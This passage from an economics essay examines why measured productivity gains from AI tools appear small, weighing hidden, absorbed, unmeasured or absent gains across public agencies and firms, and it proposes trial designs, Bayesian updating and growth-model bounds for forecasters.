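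Independent checks offer only limited support for large unmeasured gains in quality. Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions rated the quality of their own work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users rated theirs. Judgments by other people were less encouraging. Reviewers of asylum decisions saw no difference in quality. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports on a tool that an English police force used to write witness statements from recorded interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The statements were harder to read than those officers wrote, and some contained details the AI had made up. The slight fall in appeals in Pakistan is the best sign of improvement.

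None of these trials was designed to detect workers hiding gains. The court results show that public employees sometimes let a gain appear in official records, but not whether they let all of it appear. If a clerk could have completed 15 more documents a day but stopped at 10, her result would still have looked like a success. Every tool in these trials also helped a person with only part of a job. An agent that handled cases from start to finish would leave a worker with less control over how much of the gain her manager saw, but none of these trials tested one.

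### A trial that could detect hiding

Researchers could start by changing who sees the answers to a survey. Suppose they ask everyone with an AI tool how many minutes it saves a day, but randomly divide the staff into three groups:

- Group A knows that only outside researchers will see the answers.
- Group B knows that each person's manager will see her answer.
- Group C knows the same as Group B, but the managers have promised in writing not to raise anyone's caseload for three years.

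All of this would have to be true, for ethical reasons and because staff would soon find out if it were not. If the average reported saving is 26 minutes in Group A, 19 in Group B and 25 in Group C, people are hiding savings because they fear more work. If Group C also reports 19, they may not believe the promise, or they may be embarrassed to admit how much they rely on AI. If Group B reports more than Group A, staff are exaggerating to impress their managers or to keep the tool.

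This would not take many people. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

people per group = 2 × (2.8 × s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the difference they hope to detect. With a standard deviation of 25 minutes and a difference of 7, they need 200 people in each group, or 600 in all. The cross-government Copilot survey had more than ten times as many respondents. Its organisers could have run this test by adding a few sentences to the questionnaire, if managers had agreed to take part.

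Researchers would have to vary both the tool and the promise across whole offices to find out whether staff hold back output, because a survey can show only what people are willing to say. The numbers below are invented examples of how many cases each caseworker might close in a day.

| | No promise | Promise to leave targets, posts and budget alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| AI tool | 8.1 | 8.5 |

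In offices without the tool, the promise raises output by 0.1 cases a day, because staff stop hiding slack unrelated to AI. In offices with the tool, it raises output by 0.4. The 0.3 difference is the hidden gain from AI. An ordinary trial would compare only the two offices without the promise and show that the tool added 0.1 cases a day.

The offices would need a backlog, or there would be no extra cases to close. They would also need to already reward good results, and in the same way, because salaried staff who gain nothing from extra output may not produce it even when it is safe. Both the finance ministry and managers would have to make the promise, since either could break it. Researchers should also time a sample of whole cases, including corrections, and have someone recheck decisions without knowing which office made them. Otherwise they could mistake rushed work for a gain that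 staff had been hiding.

This second trial would be expensive. A difference of 0.3 cases is about 4 percent of output. If output per caseworker typically differs by 5 percent between offices after allowing for past performance, the researchers would need about 56 offices in each of the four groups, or more than 220 in total, to detect it. They would also have to ask staff whether they believed the promise, because if output did not rise, the reason could equally be that staff disbelieved it or that there was no hidden gain.

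## What does a missing gain tell a forecaster about AI?

Private firms have no finance ministry that cuts their budgets when they save money. If AI gains failed to appear only in public agencies, the way governments fund and supervise those agencies would be a likely cause. If gains also fail to appear in firms, government funding can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison does not rule out every kind of hiding, because employees of a firm may fear higher targets as much as officials do. Roy's machine operators, for example, worked for a private company. But the owner of a firm keeps the profit from any gain she discovers, so she has no reason to hide it from a funder, as the head of an agency might. Division heads in a large company are somewhere in between.

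### Copilot in 66 companies

Microsoft recruited 7,137 office workers in 66 large firms and gave a random half of them Copilot for six months. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared the two halves using records that Microsoft's programs keep automatically, so the results do not depend on workers' estimates of the time they saved.

Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without, or about 16 minutes per working day. Many licence holders seldom used the tool. Those who became regular users because of the licence saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent of the time a typical participant had spent on email. Regular users may also have finished documents faster, but they spent as long in meetings as before and did not write significantly more documents.

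People in profit-making companies also saved time without visibly producing more. One reason may be that each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool. A worker can answer email faster on her own, but she can't shorten a meeting unless other people change what they do.

Dillon and colleagues could not see what anyone wrote and had no clear measure of productivity. The workers may have produced better documents, worked in programs the study did not track, or gone home earlier.

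### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, chatbots had made no detectable difference to users' pay or hours, and the study rules out average effects above 2 percent. The result was the same for daily users and for workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use.

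Users reported saving an average of only 2.8 percent of their time, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that 3 to 7 percent of any productivity gain reached workers, according to *Generative AI is not replacing jobs or hurting wages at all*. For someone who earns £30,000 a year, 2.8 percent is £840, and her share would be between £25 and £59, a pay rise too small for the study to have detected.

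Flat pay doesn't show that output was flat. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether firms that used chatbots sold more. An employer who kept the entire gain as profit would look the same in their data as one who gained nothing.

The workers' accounts suggest that other tasks absorbed much of the gain. About 85 percent of users said they moved saved time to other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks. Chatbots also created work, including for about a tenth of the teachers who had never used one, mostly in dealing with pupils who had.

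Most users were therefore not hiding spare time to rest, although some may have been reluctant to admit resting. They could still have kept quiet about how fast the first task had become. Humlum told Fortune, as quoted by Futurism, that workers are "not exactly knocking on the boss's door asking for more work". Workers have little reason to ask for more when so little of the gain reaches their pay.

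### What executives have noticed

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of the executives said it had not affected labour productivity over the previous three years.

The survey defined labour productivity as sales per employee. That figure changes for many reasons, so an executive could easily miss an increase of 1 or 2 percent. Her staff might also be hiding a gain from her. But these executives have much less reason to hide a gain than the head of an agency does, and few of them reported one.

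They were more optimistic about the next three years, expecting AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent in total. The American executives expected 2.25 percent, which is still less than 1 percent a year and far below the growth required by the numerical definition of transformative AI.

### Software, where someone counts every stage

The point where a gain disappears is easiest to see in programming, because software records each stage of the work. A developer saves changes as a "commit", then submits a "pull request" so colleagues can review the changes before adding them to the main program. Later the team packages the program as a release.

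In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. The table shows each measure as a multiple of what it would have been without AI.

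| Stage | Developers on GitHub, all AI coding tools | Firms, after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 1.30 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.20 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| Finished work | 1.3 (releases) | No significant change; at most 1.12 (completed tasks) |

The first column is higher partly because it covers people who adopted the tools, while the second covers whole firms, including staff who never used them. In both columns, much of the gain disappears by the final stage.

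Chen and Stratton found that code review became a bottleneck after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent more of the code back for changes. Some of this is an absorbed gain, because the firm uses the time its programmers save to check code. But if reviewers are correcting errors that a human programmer would not have made, that part of the gain never existed.

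Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the later stages, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simple case where code and human work matter equally, doubling the code while people do the same amount of work raises output by about 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

These are still measured gains. A 30 percent rise in releases is large, and Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12 percent allows for an increase twice as large as the one in the office of 100 caseworkers. It is less clear that users benefited. Demirer and colleagues found that developers published more new apps on most of the big app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them.

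Counts from early stages can also mislead because people can inflate them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. Such a target gives engineers a strong reason to show what AI can do, but also some reason to inflate the count by splitting one change into two.

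### The companies that build AI

Companies that make AI should be the best placed to get results from it. By autumn 2026, AI was writing more than 75 percent of production code at Google DeepMind, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Yet in October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

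The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if each advance is harder than the last, because AI could then be doing a lot of the work while the lab only keeps up its earlier pace. The audiences also differed. Reporting a large speed-up in a safety document may invite stricter controls, while reporting it in an interview may impress investors. The interview included no measurement, so the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers.

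Anthropic, a rival company, seems to have gained more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

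Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers, but it let METR publish the size of the gain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to double in speed. Fear of competitors gives a company reason to conceal how it made a gain, but an official who fears a higher target has reason to conceal the gain itself.

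In all this evidence, gains shrink or vanish even in organisations with no treasury setting their budgets, so a forecaster can explain a missing gain at an agency without appealing to its budget incentives. Agencies may still lose more of the gain than firms do. Researchers could test this by giving the same tool to people who do nearly the same work in both sectors, such as claims handlers at an insurance company and at a benefits office.

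### Predictions that separate the four explanations

If staff are hiding gains because of future targets, the gains should appear first among those who will not face the targets. A temporary caseworker whose contract ends before the next review loses nothing by working at full speed. With the same tool and the same kind of case, her output should rise by more than a permanent colleague's. The other three explanations do not predict this. Temporary staff may learn new software faster, though, so the comparison should also include a tool that gives staff no way to hide saved time, such as one that assigns cases automatically.

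The GitHub data provide a rough version of this test. Many people who publish code there work on their own projects, with no manager to raise their quota, yet the gain still shrank sharply between commit and release. Companies pay for some of the public code, so hiding could explain part of the loss, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

Monitoring is a less reliable test for hidden gains than it seems. If an employer starts to log how long each case takes, the logs might reveal a hidden gain, or staff might slow down while they are being monitored, as Roy's colleagues did for the time-study men. Chen and Stratton's data come from a platform that companies buy to track their engineers. The companies could see the extra code their engineers wrote, but they still did not finish significantly more work.

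An absorbed gain should appear when managers remove whatever is using it up. If code review is the bottleneck, a firm that hires more reviewers, or safely automates part of the review, should complete more tasks with the same programmers and the same AI. Promising to leave targets alone should make little difference. Competition should also help over time, but it is a poor test of whether workers are hiding gains, because it can push employers to cut piece rates, which makes workers hold back.

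If a gain exists but has not been measured, better measurement should reveal it in old records from the date the tool arrived, without anyone changing how they work. Suppose a benefits office reviews three years of decisions and finds that errors fell by a fifth in the month it introduced AI. An incentive introduced later could not have caused that drop. In a private market, customer behavior provides another check, because customers can pay more for a better product or use it more. The app marketplaces show no sign of this so far, although good new apps may take longer than three months to attract users.

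If AI has produced no gain, bonuses may make people work harder, but they should raise output equally in offices with and without AI. Reported output should rise once managers replace the tool with one that is good enough, even if they leave pay, targets and measurement unchanged. Software has followed this pattern to some extent. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the earliest tools, which suggested code as a programmer typed, raised releases by 10 percent, compared with 30 percent for all generations of tools together.

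### How old was the tool?

The British Copilot trials and the latest Danish survey date from late 2024, and the Microsoft experiment ended that October. AI has changed a lot since then. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At the start, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

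Freelance projects differ from casework because they usually come with a clear brief and end in a product the client can inspect, while a caseworker may have to spend a week chasing a missing document. Claude Fable 5.2 also still fell short on more than half of the projects. But the change over 13 months was so large that a trial from 2024 can only show the effect of the tools available then.

That is a good reason to discount an old finding that AI did not help. It is a much weaker reason to expect hidden, absorbed or unmeasured gains to appear, because a better model does not reorganise an office or change how its output is measured. A caseworker who saves two hours a day also has more to lose by reporting it than one who saves 26 minutes.

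### How far should a belief move?

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a missing gain should change their minds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AI is very useful ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

The numbers that follow are illustrative. A forecaster is 50 percent confident that an AI tool is very useful for office work. She then learns that an agency has used it for a year and reported no gain. She thinks this had an 80 percent chance of happening even if the tool is very useful, because agencies often fail to report gains, and a 95 percent chance if it is not. Her odds were even and are now 80 to 95, so her confidence falls only to about 46 percent.

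The same news should lower her confidence much more if it comes from a firm that counts finished work, has a queue of orders and pays staff for what they complete. She might then put the chances at 0.2 and 0.9, which would reduce her confidence to about 18 percent.

| Who reports | Chance of no reported gain if AI is very useful | If it is not | Confidence after no reported gain | Confidence after a reported gain |
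|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agency | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% | 80% |
| Firm with metered output | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18% | 89% |
| Agency that must show savings | 0.30 | 0.40 | 43% | 54% |

A gain reported by an ordinary agency is much stronger evidence about whether an AI tool helps than a missing gain is. A reported gain is weaker evidence if the agency has a savings target, as the British departments do, because it may claim a gain whether or not the tool helped.

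Chen and Stratton's results suggest that 0.2 may be too low even for a firm that counts everything. If the forecaster raises the figure to 0.5, her confidence falls to 36 percent instead of 18. She should use the lower figure only where one person's task produces the finished product, with no later stage to delay it.

The 0.8 for agencies depends on three steps that must all happen before a useful tool leads to a reported gain. Staff have to disclose the time they save, managers have to turn it into output or lower costs, and someone has to measure the result. If the chances of these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance of all three is 0.21, which leaves about 0.8 for no reported gain. If staff never hid the time they saved, the first chance would be 1, the chance of no reported gain would drop to 0.7, and the forecaster's confidence would fall to 42 percent instead of 46. On these numbers, she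 should draw nearly the same conclusion about AI whether or not officials are hiding gains. Hiding matters more to her forecast of when the gains will appear.

Reports of missing gains can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent reports like the first would lower the forecaster's probability from 50 percent to about 15. But if statisticians set the output of ten American agencies equal to their costs, missing gains at those agencies are more like a single report, because the same accounting rule would hide a gain at every one of them.

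If a trial tested an older tool, the forecaster needs one more step to apply the result to today's tools. Suppose the metered firm used a tool from 2024, so the fall from 50 to 18 percent is in her confidence that the 2024 tool was very useful. She thinks today's tools are 95 percent likely to be very useful if the 2024 tool was, and 60 percent likely if it was not. Her confidence in today's tools then falls from about 78 percent to 66, a much smaller drop than for the 2024 tool.

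### When every missing gain has an excuse

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and excuse every missing gain. If an agency reports no gain, she decides staff are hiding it. If staff say openly that they saved no time, she blames an old model, and if the model is new, she says the office has not reorganised yet. Each excuse is sometimes right, but if she always accepts one, no trial can test her theory.

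A forecaster who sets the chance of no reported gain at 0.95 whether or not AI is very useful could read a hundred disappointing evaluations and remain at 50 percent. She would also have to ignore every success, because she gave a reported gain the same 0.05 chance either way. The forecaster with the original numbers is more consistent. She puts an 87.5 percent chance on no reported gain, which would lower her confidence by about 4 points, and a 12.5 percent chance on a reported gain, which would raise it by 30. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out.

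The best protection is to choose the numbers before the results arrive. Someone who believes the gains are hidden could predict that, within a year, AI will increase case closures among temporary caseworkers by at least 5 percentage points more than among permanent ones. Someone who attributes the missing gain to old tools could choose a test of whole cases and write down the score at which she expects output to rise. If the tool reaches that score and output stays flat, she should lower her confidence in her explanation rather than pick a higher score.

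The forecaster should also look for cases where a missing gain has fewer possible explanations. She can learn more from a benefits office with a long queue, a count of finished cases and independent checks of its decisions than from dozens of surveys of head-office staff. If an AI agent handles whole cases there for a year and the office clears its queue no faster, she can't easily blame a lack of demand or a lack of output data. She would still have to check whether a later stage, such as a supervisor's signature, was holding the cases up.

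## How far could slow public agencies hold back the economic effects of AI?

Suppose government produces 15 percent of a country's output and gains nothing from AI, while AI raises everyone else's output by 2 percent. Total output then rises by 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 percent. In the United States, government's share was only 11.3 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Value Added by Industry* (2025) in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. Total output there would rise by about 1.8 percent.

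The 11.3 percent includes the work of teachers and soldiers, so the office work that AI assistants help with is only a fraction of it. The figure excludes pensions and benefits, which government only passes on.

The same proportion applies however fast the rest of the economy grows. If output outside government grew by 20 percent a year and government output did not grow at all, total growth would be 17.7 percent, which would still be extraordinary. Part of the loss could also be an artifact of measurement, because American statisticians value most government output at what it costs to produce.

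But this calculation assumes that the rest of the economy doesn't depend on government and that agencies' share of the economy stays the same.

### When the slow part becomes the expensive part

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while slow ones take up more of it. A caseworker's pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or she will leave, so if she closes no more cases than before, each case costs more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

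Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to AI. They assume that tasks are "weak links", meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Eventually machines do almost everything, but their products become so cheap that they make up only about a third of GDP. People earn the other two-thirds from the few tasks they still do.

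A simple formula shows what this could mean for agencies. Let s be their share of output at the start. AI makes the rest of the economy A times as productive, and agencies do not improve. Total output, as a multiple of its starting level, is then

Y = 1/((1 − s)/A + s)

With s at 0.15, a tenfold rise in A increases output to 1/(0.085 + 0.15), or about 4.3 times its original level. However much A rises, output can't exceed 1/0.15, or 6.7 times its original level. If s is instead the American share of 11.3 percent, the figures are 5.0 and 8.8.

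When gains are small, the formula and the simple sum give almost the same result. If A is 1.06, as in the office of 100 caseworkers, output rises by about 5 percent under both. Slow agencies become a serious bottleneck only once AI has made most other work far more productive.

The formula also assumes that nobody moves between agencies and the rest of the economy, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily people can replace one thing with another. At zero they need the two in fixed proportions, and at 1 they spend a constant share of their income on each. The table keeps s at 0.15 and varies these two assumptions.

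| Elasticity | No one changes sector: output when A is 10 | Upper limit | People move freely: output when A is 10 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 44 |
| 1 | 7.1 | None | 7.1 | None |

The limit of 6.7 therefore may not hold if AI frees people from other work and agencies can hire them, because a country can then make up for slow caseworkers by employing more of them. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a tenfold rise in A, about 36 percent of all workers would work in public agencies. A hiring freeze to save money would make the bottleneck worse.

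Economists disagree about the elasticity too. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 but note that estimates range from below 1 to above it. Their figure comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, so it may not fit public services. Small changes in the elasticity can greatly alter a forecast. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. A weak-link formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2, whereas an elasticity of 0.5 would double GDP.

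Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, objects that slow total growth is compatible with radical change and much higher living standards. In the example with s at 0.15 and nobody changing sector, people have ten times as much of everything except public services, while total output grows only 4.3-fold. Someone who wants to know whether AI has changed daily life should therefore look at individual industries as well as GDP.

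History gives the weak-link view some support. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87 percent of total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks firms automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If they are right, an agency that keeps buying better AI to draft the same letters will soon stop gaining from it unless it also keeps finding new tasks to automate.

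### Agencies as gatekeepers

A licensing office that costs little to run may delay a large amount of economic output. Suppose a finished power station that will produce £120m of electricity a year is waiting for its operating licence. Each month of delay postpones £10m of output, while the official reviewing the application may earn £4,000 a month. If she has found a way to review applications in half the time but hides it and issues the licence no sooner, the delay costs other people far more than her salary.

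Approval also takes up a growing share of a project's time as AI speeds up the rest. If a project takes two years to design, two to approve and two to build, and AI makes design and construction ten times as fast, the total falls from six years to 2.4, two of which are spent on approval.

How much a delay reduces total output depends on how fast the economy is growing. If every improvement reached users two years late, output would always be at the level it could have reached two years earlier. That is a loss of about 4 percent if the economy grows 2 percent a year, and about 31 percent if it grows 20 percent a year. These figures are upper bounds, because many improvements don't need anyone's approval. A constant delay also leaves the growth rate unchanged.

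A growing queue is worse. If an agency decides 100 applications a month and receives 150, it has 600 waiting after a year, which is six months' work. From then on, the number of projects it approves doesn't rise, however many good ones people propose. AI could cause such a queue by making applications easier to write.

Faster officials can't remove every delay. Researchers running a drug trial have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, and the law may give neighbours a fixed period to object to a building. Some reviews also prevent accidents that would do more harm than the delay.

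Growth models are little help in estimating the size of the gatekeeping effect. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, includes several kinds of bottleneck but not rules that might stop AI from doing the work of lawyers or judges. Korinek and colleagues leave out political economy altogether. Neither quantifies delays in permits, drug approval, procurement or courts.

The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan shows that a gatekeeper can speed up, but it doesn't show how much people lose while their cases wait. Forecasts that include gatekeeping should therefore give a wide range of estimates. The range should be wider for power stations and medicines than for software, which people can usually release without a permit.

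Slow procurement can also leave agencies themselves with outdated AI. If an agency chose the best AI agent available in October 2025 and took 13 months to buy it, the Remote Labor Index results suggest that far better agents were on sale by the time the purchase was complete.

### What AI has added so far

So far, AI has affected the American economy mainly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what GDP would have been without the data centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about three-quarters of that went on imports. The extra spending had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

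Those figures leave out any productivity gain. Furman thinks one is beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he estimated that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019, according to the Chinese-language article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find a small effect so far, and think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

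Slow public agencies can't explain much of the lack of a clear productivity gain from AI. If AI had raised productivity by 5 percent everywhere outside government, productivity across the whole economy would have risen by more than 4 percent, and economists would not be debating whether the gain was visible.

One good quarter is also weak evidence for a forecast. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That change in the growth rate is larger than the entire productivity effect Furman attributes to AI.

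### What forecasters assume about slow organisations

The smallest well-known forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. In Fortune (2024), he put the fraction at 4.6 percent within a decade and the average saving at 14 percent. He concluded that total factor productivity would rise by 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.06 percent a year.

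Acemoglu's 4.6 percent already includes the effect of slow adoption, because it covers only tasks that AI will meaningfully affect within ten years. It is unclear how much of his caution is about the technology and how much is about the organisations using it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu's 14 percent also comes from studies of tools that existed by 2024.

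Other sceptics expect AI to become very capable but to spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its economic effects will take decades, because people and institutions change slowly. Many economists seem to agree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, only slightly above the usual official forecasts.

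The survey also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent a year, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. They cited bottlenecks in human labour, shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity.

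Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. More evidence about AI's abilities may therefore not settle the argument. The experts answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and some may have changed their minds since.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI able to do almost any job could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast, since people could add AI workers much more quickly than human ones. They consider nine objections, including regulation, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. But they caution against high confidence, partly because nobody knows how strongly regulators will respond. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil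 and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent, provided somebody builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

The main economic argument against expecting explosive growth from AI is that weak links, the tasks that remain slow, limit the gains from speeding up others. Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy instead improves as computing has, growth doesn't explode until around 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that its numbers may change.

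Some critics think even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario is too slow. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in that scenario, because it assumes earlier automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both arguments depend on how soon AI can take over the remaining human tasks and whether the law allows it.

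Korinek and colleagues make the role of slow organisations easiest to see, because they give it a separate number. For modest gains, their model implies roughly

rise in total factor productivity = 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the fraction of tasks AI can affect, d is the fraction of those tasks on which people actually use it, and a is the gain each time, in logarithms. Their three scenarios for 2030 raise GDP by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above what it would be without AI. They attach no probabilities to them.

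In the extreme scenario, m is 0.5, d is 0.6 and a is 0.8, so the formula gives a productivity gain of about 14 percent. If everyone adopted AI as slowly as in the modest scenario, where d is 0.2, the gain would be only about 5 percent. But if only government were that slow, the gain would still be about 13 percent, because government is just 11.3 percent of the economy (assuming it has a typical mix of tasks). The formula is a rough approximation for changes this large, and it leaves out gatekeeping. Still, a forecaster who expects slow organisations to hold AI back has to assume that private businesses will be slow too.

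### AI that handles whole cases

The caseworkers in earlier examples could hide a time saving because only they knew how long a case took with AI. They would lose much of that private knowledge if an AI agent handled cases from start to finish, because the software would log when each case began and ended, and the supplier's bill might show how many cases the agent had closed.

Managers could still hide the gain from the finance ministry. Suppose the office of 100 caseworkers gives an agent the 500 easiest of its 800 daily cases. The easy cases used to take caseworkers 22 minutes each, and the 300 harder ones take 111. The agent now handles 63 percent of the cases but only a quarter of the work, so the office needs 75 caseworkers. If its director tells the ministry that the hard cases take 148 minutes each, all 100 posts look necessary. The ministry could not check her figure against the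 agent's logs, because they cover only the easy cases.

The ministry could catch her if the office had recorded easy and hard cases separately before it started using the agent. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of AI agents should therefore collect those records now.

Staff would also gain new information that their managers lack, because somebody has to decide how many of the agent's decisions need checking and which to reject. Caseworkers who fear for their jobs could reject sound decisions, much as the cutters in Sialkot told factory owners that the new die did not work. A manager could test for this by mixing in decisions that independent experts had already judged correct.

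Larger savings are harder to conceal but give people more to protect. Officials can use up six posts' worth of time by taking longer breaks. With 25 spare posts, some people would visibly have little to do unless the director found them other work or doubled the amount of checking. She might do either openly, which would absorb the gain without hiding it.

These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives rather than evidence from trials. Chen and Stratton's study of software companies suggests that better records alone may achieve little.

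If AI agents did take over nearly all of an agency's work, the bottleneck would largely disappear. With s at 0.15 and a tenfold rise in A, the formula puts output at 4.3 times its original level if agencies do not improve. If AI also made 95 percent of agencies' work ten times as productive, and people did the rest at the old pace, output would be 9.4 times its original level. But requiring a person to make every decision could keep much more than 5 percent of the work at the old pace.

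### Forecasting four things separately

"Will AI transform government by 2030?" is a poor forecasting question because it could mean at least four things. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent confident that AI will be able to decide most benefit claims by then. If it can, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the benefits agency will use it widely. If the agency does, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that claimants will get noticeably more or better service. If they do, she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the improvement will appear in official statistics.

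Her answer could then be 90 percent for capability, 45 percent for adoption, 27 percent for real output or 8 percent for measured output. Two forecasters who agree on every step could appear to disagree widely because they are answering about different steps. The table lists questions that avoid this problem.

| What to forecast | A question that says so | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2027, will an AI agent decide 1,000 unseen benefit cases as accurately as caseworkers, for less money? | A sample with too many easy cases |
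| Adoption | In December 2028, will agents close at least 30 percent of the agency's new claims with no work by staff? | Counting software licences |
| Real output | For the same kinds of claim, will the typical claimant get a correct decision at least 20 percent sooner in 2028 than in 2026? | Starting the clock later, or rejecting difficult claims |
| Measured output | Will the first official estimate of public service productivity growth for 2028 exceed 1.5 percent? | Later revisions, and output that statisticians set equal to inputs |

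Karger and colleagues similarly told respondents that their scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. They counted a capability as achieved only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Korinek and colleagues asked nearly 11,000 American adults separate questions about what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how much people would use it. The median answers implied that AI could affect 44 percent of the economy's tasks, and that people would use it for 40 percent of those tasks.

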